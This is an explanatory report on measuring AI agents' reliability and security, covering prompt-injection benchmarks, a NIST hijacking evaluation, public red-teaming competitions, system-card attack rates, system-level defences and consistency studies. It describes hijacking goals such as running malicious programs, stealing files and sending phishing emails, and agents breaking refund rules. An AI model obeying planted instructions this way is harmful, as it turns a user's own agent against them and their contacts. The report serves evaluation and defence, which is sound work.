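Some evaluators try several attacks in each scenario and count the scenario as a failure for the agent if any of them succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with four attacks, and the success rate was about 10% higher than with the best single attack. As with AutoAttack, combining attacks comes closer to the worst case than any single attack does.

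Results also need to state what the attacker is assumed to know. In another test of GPT-4o, a general attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases, compared with 47.7% when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model. A wrong guess about either name cut the rate to about 23%. An evaluator who gives the attacker wrong information could therefore halve the measured success rate and make an agent look more secure than it is.

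### The US government's hijacking evaluation

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had been one of the best at resisting the existing attacks in AgentDojo. The institute fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious goals for the attacker, such as running a program from an unknown website, copying all of the user's files and sending personalised phishing emails.

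They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in the Workspace environment and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly how a company uses its agent. Both tests used the same model and differed only in the effort put into attacking it. As with the defences for image classifiers, a low success rate for older attacks was little guide to how well the agent would resist an adaptive attacker.

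NIST also broke down the results by goal, for a set of five with very different consequences:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor authentication code, which helps protect an account
- sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- stealing and deleting the user's largest files, then demanding a ransom

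The attacks had an average success rate of 57%, but they achieved some goals much more often than others. Running the malicious program often succeeded and could have let the attacker take over the user's computer. Stealing files succeeded less often but could still do great damage. The average gives a harmless email as much weight as either of these, so a company that cared mainly about its files would learn little from it.

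The institute repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be almost exactly 100%. About a fifth of the attacks apparently failed all 25 times, as would be expected if some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. The attacks did not change between attempts, so the 80% does not include what an attacker might learn from earlier failures.

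### Public competitions

A competition lets many people search for weaknesses at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) analysed one held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 language models. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes.

There were 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a policy for the agent and a specific violation that participants had to cause. An automated judge graded the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The results look very different under three counting rules:

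| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts as a share of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Successful attacks as a share of user sessions | 12.7% |
| Target violations that participants managed to cause | 100% |

Someone could quote the first figure to argue that attacks on agents rarely work, or the last to argue that no agent is safe. The 12.7% figure is useful for comparing models, but it depends on how skilled the participants were and how hard they tried. Zou and colleagues warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model was added late, after participants had had time to practise on the others.

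The success rate per session also depended heavily on where participants put the attack:

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting forbidden objectives | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions were the hardest violation to cause by talking to the agent but the easiest to cause indirectly, through material it read. Judging by the overall rate of 12.7%, about a third of the sessions used indirect attacks. If all of them had, the overall rate would have been 27.1% with the same agents. An airline whose agent reads outside documents should therefore look at the indirect rate separately.

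Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per violation, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of violations, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Because the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on some model, these rates are higher than a typical attacker would achieve with untested text, and closer to what an attacker could achieve by copying attacks that others had found.

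A later competition focused on indirect attacks and included agents that write code or operate a computer. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models.

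Attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones too, but the reverse was much less common. An evaluator could therefore collect attacks on the most secure model available and run them on the others. However, Zou and colleagues found that attacks usually work best on the model they were written for, so the comparison would be biased against the model used to collect them.

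### What current system cards report

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. The following figures are for models released in 2026, all of which already have successors.

| Model | What the developer tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
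| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Writing code, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks in several environments | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site. The model resisted every attack while writing code but was often vulnerable when it operated a computer through its screen. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker less than the simple formula suggests. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario, but all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of them.

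Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, took the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card of June 2026. The test used 200 attempts per scenario, so the success rate depends heavily on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded and the attempts are independent, anywhere from 0.41% to 56% of scenarios could have had at least one success. The share would be near the bottom of this range if one scenario accounted for most of the successes and near the top if they were spread evenly.

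OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that on the Sol version, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%. On two other versions, Terra and Luna, indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. These rates are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a company using the model will suffer an attack.

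OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference measures an improvement in the model only if the attacks and environments stayed the same. With 100 independent attempts per scenario, a 2.87% success rate could mean that at least one attack succeeds in anywhere from 3% to 95% of scenarios.

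These results don't establish whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are more secure, because the companies used different attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts. Even within one company's results, comparing Fable 5's 0.41% with Opus 4.6's 17.8% would mostly mean comparing coding with computer use. Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but a newer card doesn't make the two companies' results comparable.

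Tests also differ in which safeguards surround the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, and monitoring after launch. An attack success rate for a model without those safeguards and monitoring can't be compared fairly with one for a complete service.

External benchmarks are better for comparing models because one organisation sets the rules for all of them. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models from several companies on long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and uses programs to check whether the attacker succeeded.

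PromptArmor describes its FrontierBreach benchmark as the only known one with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That is evidence that the model has a weakness, but it does not show how often attackers will find it. PromptArmor designed the benchmark to achieve high attack success rates, and because it sells security products, it benefits from showing that agents are vulnerable.

To make their figures comparable, developers could publish the number of scenarios, the rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, and the results with and without safeguards. They could also state who wrote the attacks, how much the attackers knew and whether the attackers could adapt after a failure. None of the figures in the table measures usefulness under attack, so a model could have achieved any of them partly by refusing to continue.

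### Testing the whole system

A test of the model measures how often it tries to do what the attacker wants, while a test of the whole system measures what happens next, including whether other software stops the action. Suppose planted text causes the refund agent's model to try to pay a stranger in 5% of runs. If the payment service accepts only refunds to the card used for the booking, the stranger receives nothing, even though the model still fails in 5% of runs.

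A limit of this kind doesn't depend on how the attacker words the planted text. The airline can test it without writing any attacks. It can assume the attacker already controls the model and send forbidden requests directly to the payment service. If the service rejects every kind of forbidden payment, a cleverer attack on the model won't get one through. The airline also has to test the agent's other tools, because an agent that can't pay a stranger may still be able to email them a customer's records.

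Permissions can also change with the task. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter, which makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads untrusted material. An agent asked to summarise emails would choose only the tool for reading them, so planted text couldn't make it send an email. The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%.

In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent that handles refund requests must be able to pay refunds, and an attacker may need only that ability. Even a perfect tool filter cannot prevent these attacks, so whether they succeed depends on the model. With the filter, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of all cases on average. If all of those successes came from this group, the attacker succeeded in about 44% of it. The 7.5% average would then be reassuring for an agent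 that only summarises emails, but not for one that makes payments.

The filter also works less well when an agent can't determine in advance which tools it will need. It could fail if a user gives the agent several tasks without clearing its memory, because planted text from an early task would still be in memory when a later task required more powerful tools. AgentDojo did not test this. A system test should therefore include sessions as long as those in real use.

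Another approach is to put a separate guard model between the agent and its tools to check each action before it happens. *StepGuard* (2026) tests such a guard by measuring the attack success rate and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes. One of its benchmarks, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties. For example, an airline's partner might require customers to include a reference number with their claim, and a guard that blocks every outside instruction would make the claim fail.

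Limits on data flow control what information can pass between parts of the system. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a design in which one model plans the work and isolated models read the untrusted material. The isolated models can return results only in a restricted form. For the refund agent, an isolated model might return a flight number and either "cancelled" or "not cancelled", so a sentence about another card could not reach the model that makes payments.

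This design still can't guarantee that the result is true. If the attacker's text causes the reader to report a flight as cancelled, the agent may pay a refund that the policy forbids. It will have followed its user's instructions and used only permitted tools, so a test that checks only for payments to a stranger's card will miss the attack. The airline would have to check the refund against its own flight records, and include that check in the test.

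## Whether more accurate systems are also more consistent, robust and secure

Whether more accurate systems are also more consistent, robust and secure depends on the property and on how close accuracy is to 100%. If they were always better on all three, a buyer could choose by average accuracy and skip the extra tests.

### The objection that capable systems will be reliable anyway

An agent that solves every task on every run is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence. Developers might therefore argue that reliability will follow if they just keep raising accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compare this to the fairness argument that a classifier with no errors can't make more errors for one group of people than for another.

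They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching. They expect agents to stay far from it for some time, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

How close to 100% an agent must get is a matter of judgement. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without supervision. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this range. If the airline's agent handled 10,000 refund requests a day, it would fail ten times a day at 99.9% and once every ten days at 99.999%, compared with 100 times a day at 99%.

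### What accuracy guarantees by arithmetic

Some links between accuracy and consistency hold by definition, so finding them in test results is not evidence of anything. Pass^k always lies between Aᵏ and A, where A is average accuracy (pass@1), and outcome consistency is always at least (2A − 1)².

| Average accuracy | Possible pass^5 | Possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% to 20% | 0.36 to 1 |
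| 50% | 3% to 50% | 0 to 1 |
| 80% | 33% to 80% | 0.36 to 1 |
| 95% | 77% to 95% | 0.81 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% to 99% | 0.96 to 1 |

An agent with 99% accuracy looks consistent even if it is as erratic as that accuracy allows, while an accuracy of 50% indicates almost nothing about consistency. The minimum outcome consistency is the same at 20% accuracy as at 80%, because the measure counts consistent failure as fully consistent.

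To find out whether accuracy and consistency are related in practice, researchers have to compare agents with similar accuracy or check how far each agent's consistency is above the minimum possible at its accuracy.

### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors.

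The researchers ran every task five times, with the temperature set to 0 where the model allowed it. Besides running the perturbation tests described earlier, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Measures | Main results |
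|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Outcomes often differed between runs, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, reworded instructions | Most models were near the maximum on the first two, but sensitivity to wording varied widely |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
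| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, severity of violations | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Discrimination is whether an agent reports higher confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. The Brier score combines discrimination with calibration. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

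The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench, where an agent has a limited set of tools, than on the open web. In line with this explanation, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when tasks were reworded, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search.

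Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Alternatively, some of the smaller models may have been consistent because they failed the same tasks every time. The paper gives this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Comparing large and small models with similar accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

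### Problems with the overall score

The reliability score could make progress look slower than it was. Two ninths of it comes from the measures for tool faults and changes to the environment, and most models were already near the maximum on these, so that part of the score had little room to rise.

The upward bias in outcome consistency also makes differences look smaller. With five runs per task, any real change appears a fifth smaller than it is. For example, an improvement from 0.50 to 0.75 would appear as one from 0.60 to 0.80.

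The Brier score has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, even though its confidence contains no information. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score isn't, and it makes up a third of the overall score. The small overall gain is therefore more surprising.

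The high scores for tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but in the paper's pseudocode the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that reach the agent as faults is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the real software works this way, agents saw a fault in only about 2% of calls, so a high score mainly shows that faults were rare.

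### Other limits of the study

The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. If half the tasks had an outcome consistency of 1 and the other half 0.2, the standard error of the average would be about 0.08, and two models would have to differ by about 0.2 for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. The 165 GAIA tasks give more precise results, but the two benchmarks together cover only a narrow range of work.

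Each benchmark used a single scaffold, which could favour some models over others. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that require reproducing results from scientific papers. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. Testing only in CORE-Agent would have made GPT-5.4 look poor at this work.

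A review of an earlier version of the Princeton study, which covered 14 models, appeared on PREreview, a website for reviews of research papers. The reviewer strongly recommended the paper but raised several objections:

- The equal weights don't suit every use. A bank may care much more about broken rules than about variable costs.
- Agents' reports of their own confidence can change with the wording of the question.
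- A language model that judges the severity of failures may itself be unreliable.
- Related measures could count the same property twice, and the study didn't check how closely they were correlated.

The current paper answers some of these points. It treats the weights as a default that users can change. It defends self-reported confidence as the only practical method for ordinary users of commercial models, since companies don't give them access to the models' internal calculations. It acknowledges the problem with the judge and proposes having people check the safety scores in future work. But it doesn't report correlations between the measures.

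The blog post reports outcome consistency scores from 30% to 75% for the earlier version. These may not be comparable with the current scores because readers found a mistake in the calculation. The paper's main conclusion stayed the same after the mistake was corrected and newer models were added.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their results continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They chose their measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked the ones that showed the least progress.

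The study gives good evidence that reliability did not automatically improve with accuracy. It is less useful for estimating the size of the gap, which depends on how the overall score combines very different measures.

### Consistency in other tests

Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the Princeton researchers, ran five agents five times each on the scientific tasks and found that more accurate agents were also more consistent. However, the agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average, and an agent with that accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.74. High accuracy therefore guarantees most of the agreement between runs.

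The same test showed that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. The agents' average stated confidence was only 32.1%, and none was better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer comparison that covers a wider range of accuracy. It tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a friend or checking freight charges. The December 4 version covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, up from 12 models and 53,100 runs in the first release in November. The models worked in up to five scaffolds and at three levels of effort, with three attempts at each task in every setting.

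Most ShellBench tasks include a complication, such as outdated records or two similar accounts, and an agent has to meet every requirement to pass (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice.

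The table shows results for seven models, averaged over scaffolds and effort levels. The fourth column is pass^3 divided by pass@1, the chance that two more attempts will succeed after one has succeeded. The last column is the lowest this chance could be, given the model's accuracy.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Two more successes after one | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% | 39% |
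| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% | 38% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% | 35% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | 57% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% | 22% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% | 4% |

More accurate models were generally more likely to repeat a success, and arithmetic doesn't explain all of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's rate of repeating a success is 64% of the way from its lowest possible value to 100%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's is 33% of the way. This figure is between 59% and 69% for the six most accurate models in the study and between 33% and 52% for the other 13.

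Among models with similar accuracy, however, ranking by consistency often gives a different order from ranking by accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra is less accurate than GPT-6.1 Sol but has a higher pass^3, and the same is true of Claude Opus 5.5 and Hy4. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The difference is clearer in ThinkingBox, where GPT-5.4 was seven points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra but solved far fewer tasks in every one of 20 runs.

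The scaffold can also affect consistency without changing accuracy much. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 54.6% of attempts in a scaffold called Pi and 54.1% in Claude Code, but its pass^3 was 41.7% in Pi and 33.3% in Claude Code.

ShellBench doesn't necessarily contradict the Princeton result about smaller models, because pass^3 doesn't count consistent failure as consistency. GPT-6 Astra had both passes and failures in 26% of its groups of three attempts. The published scores for GPT-6 Luna, the least accurate model, imply a figure between 15% and 31%. Luna may therefore get the same result on all three attempts more often than Astra, even though it passes only 18.8% of attempts.

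Consistent failure can be hard to notice. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes programming agents that return the same wrong fix in all five runs of a task. A company that treated agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would accept these fixes.

Some of the inconsistency in ShellBench may come from its grader. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the ranked models, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 requirements. Each of these tasks has about eight requirements, and wrongly rejecting one fails the run. Random mistakes like this make the best agents look less consistent than they are, because more of their runs are correct and can be wrongly failed.

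A much more accurate agent is likely to repeat its successes more reliably, partly because a higher success rate makes repeated success more likely, and partly, judging by ShellBench, because fewer of its results depend on chance. A difference of a few points in accuracy is a poor guide to which of two agents is more consistent.

### Accuracy on new and altered data

The strongest evidence that accuracy and robustness improve together comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues tested many classifiers on ordinary test images and on images from a different source, such as satellite images from later years and different regions. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the ordinary ones, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and the points fell close to a straight line. The pattern held across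 different model designs, training times and amounts of training data.

There were exceptions. The relationship was much weaker for some kinds of artificial damage to images and for tissue samples from a new hospital.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some damaged images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found similar differences in systems for medical images, health records and text.

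D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The training data don't determine which features a model uses. For example, two classifiers might recognise damaged suitcases equally well, one by shape and the other by surface texture. If customers start sending blurry photographs, the one that depends on texture will probably do worse.

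The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Suppose a line predicts accuracy on new data to within two percentage points. It would be useful for choosing between models with 60% and 95% accuracy, but not between models with 94.9% and 95.0%. Leading models often have scores that close together.

Baek and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when models' accuracy on new data follows a line with their accuracy on familiar data, a similar line holds for how often two models agree. An evaluator can therefore check for the pattern without knowing the correct answers for the new data. However, Teney and colleagues (2022) found cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because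 of how they selected their models.

Miller and colleagues also differed from the Princeton study in measuring accuracy on the new data rather than the accuracy ratio. If rewording lowers an old agent's accuracy from 50% to 45% and a new agent's from 90% to 81%, the ratio is 0.9 for both, even though the new agent solves far more of the reworded tasks.

More accurate systems usually solve more tasks under ordinary changes. But higher accuracy doesn't reliably reduce the share of successes lost to a change, and you can't use it to tell which of two equally accurate systems is more robust. HELM also found a strong overall correlation between accuracy and robustness, with a few large exceptions. In Humanity's First Exam, models that were 96% to 98% accurate on single attempts differed by 12 points when they had to solve every variant of a question repeatedly.

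### Accuracy and resistance to attack

The link with accuracy is weakest for security, and improving accuracy can sometimes make a system easier to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) proves this for a simple model of classification, and its argument can be adapted to the suitcase classifier.

Suppose each photograph contains one strong clue, such as a visible dent, that indicates the correct label 95% of the time. It also contains many faint clues that together identify the label almost perfectly. An attacker can't change the strong clue but can reverse all the faint ones with changes too small to see.

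A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To reach 99% accuracy on ordinary photographs, a classifier has to trust the faint clues whenever they conflict with the strong one. An attacker can exploit this by reversing the faint clues. If p is the accuracy of the strong clue and δ is the classifier's ordinary error rate, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

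With p at 0.95 and δ at 0.01, accuracy under attack is at most 19%. Gaining four points of ordinary accuracy lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points.

Classifiers of real images may not have to trade accuracy for security. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in several common data sets. Images from different classes were much further apart than an attacker could move them, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and secure against small changes. They concluded that current training methods cause the trade-off seen in practice.

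The results on RobustBench are consistent with this, since the best CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate on ordinary inputs than the model with standard training. But accuracy alone didn't make a model secure, because the model with standard training had no robustness.

A more capable AI agent may be better at recognising a planted instruction, but it is also better at carrying one out if it obeys. In the public competition that Zou and colleagues analysed, capability had only a limited correlation with resistance to attacks. In some developers' tests, attacks succeed less often against newer models, but developers also train these models specifically to resist attacks, so the improvement can't be attributed to capability alone.

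ShellBench provides related evidence on whether accurate agents follow safety rules. Most of these rules prohibit ordinary mistakes, such as recommending a duplicate payment, so this isn't a test of security. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon had almost the same pass@1 (58.8% and 58.7%), but among attempts that met every correctness requirement, GPT-6.2 Astra broke a safety rule 4.2% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 13.8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far less accurate than Claude Fable 5.2, but both broke a rule in 6.8% of their correct attempts.

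Koc and colleagues did not measure how much harm each violation would cause. Human annotators agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked, so the exact rates are uncertain.

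## Setting requirements for a deployed agent

The same test results can qualify an agent for one job and rule it out for another. Before setting requirements, a company has to describe the job: how many cases the agent will handle, whether anyone can undo its mistakes, whether strangers can reach it, and whether a person checks its output.

### Describing the job

With a failure rate of 1%, an airline agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day would fail 100 times a day. An internal assistant that handles 20 requests a day would fail once every five days at the same rate, and a colleague could probably fix each failure by hand.

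Suppose 95 of the airline's 100 daily failures are refunds the agent wrongly refuses, four are overpayments and one is a payment to a stranger. If a developer cuts the wrong refusals to 45, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the agent still pays a stranger every day. The airline therefore needs a separate, much stricter limit for failures it can't undo.

An organization deploying an agent can also make failures easier to undo, for instance by holding each refund for an hour before sending the money. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that undo mechanisms are especially critical when nobody checks an agent's actions before they take effect.

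An agent that reads only the company's own records will mostly fail by accident. If it also reads emails and documents from outside, some of them may come from people trying to make it fail, so the company needs a security requirement too.

Human review lowers the accuracy and consistency an agent needs. Without review, every wrong decision affects a customer or the airline's accounts.

### Failures over many steps

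If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, every step is equally risky and the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents often repair mistakes, for example by searching again after finding the wrong booking. An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete 90% of the 20-step tasks instead of 82%.

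Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 80% of tasks and has a 5% error rate per step on the rest. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 87% of tasks.

The formula can overestimate the success rate if the error rate comes from short tasks. If the success rate per step falls from 99% to 98% after the tenth step, the agent completes only 74% of 20-step tasks. Errors can also carry over from one task to the next, or from one agent to another that accepts its output as true. Princeton University lists both as open research problems, because current evaluations mostly test one task at a time. Testing complete tasks, in sessions as long as those in real use, is safer than calculating their success rate from single steps.

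### How many clean trials a strict requirement needs

Suppose the airline wants to show that its agent pays the wrong person in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The airline therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a wrong payment. If it allows for one failure, it needs about 4,700.

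| Required failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The airline has to choose the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before testing starts. If it extends a failed test until the agent passes, the bound no longer holds.

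An agent that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

Princeton's leaderboard team spent an average of about $1.84 per run. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $5,500 and 300,000 would cost over $550,000. The runs must also be independent and resemble real requests, so repeating 30 tasks 100 times each is not enough.

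Requests from the airline's own customers are a good source of test cases. The agent can decide on them without paying anyone, while staff handle them as before. At 10,000 requests a day, this would produce 3,000 trials in about seven hours, although checking the decisions would take longer. If the checkers notice only 80% of wrong payments, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

None of this covers an attacker, because the bound assumes that future cases resemble the trials. An attacker can search for a sentence that makes the agent pay the wrong card and then use it in every claim, even if none of the 3,000 ordinary notices contains it.

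The airline can still limit the damage by restricting the payments its payment service accepts, because those restrictions apply regardless of what the planted text contains.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The required success rate strongly affects how much work an agent can take on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

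In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human task times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |
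| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The estimates are too uncertain for us to tell which model is better at 80%, but a buyer who needs that success rate shouldn't choose based on the 50% figures.

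These models already have successors. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the task set used for this table.

Most unsupervised work needs a success rate well above 80%. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% and 20 seconds at 99%, but both figures are rough. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

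On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task. A company that could recognise in advance the tasks on which the agent always succeeds could trust it with them.

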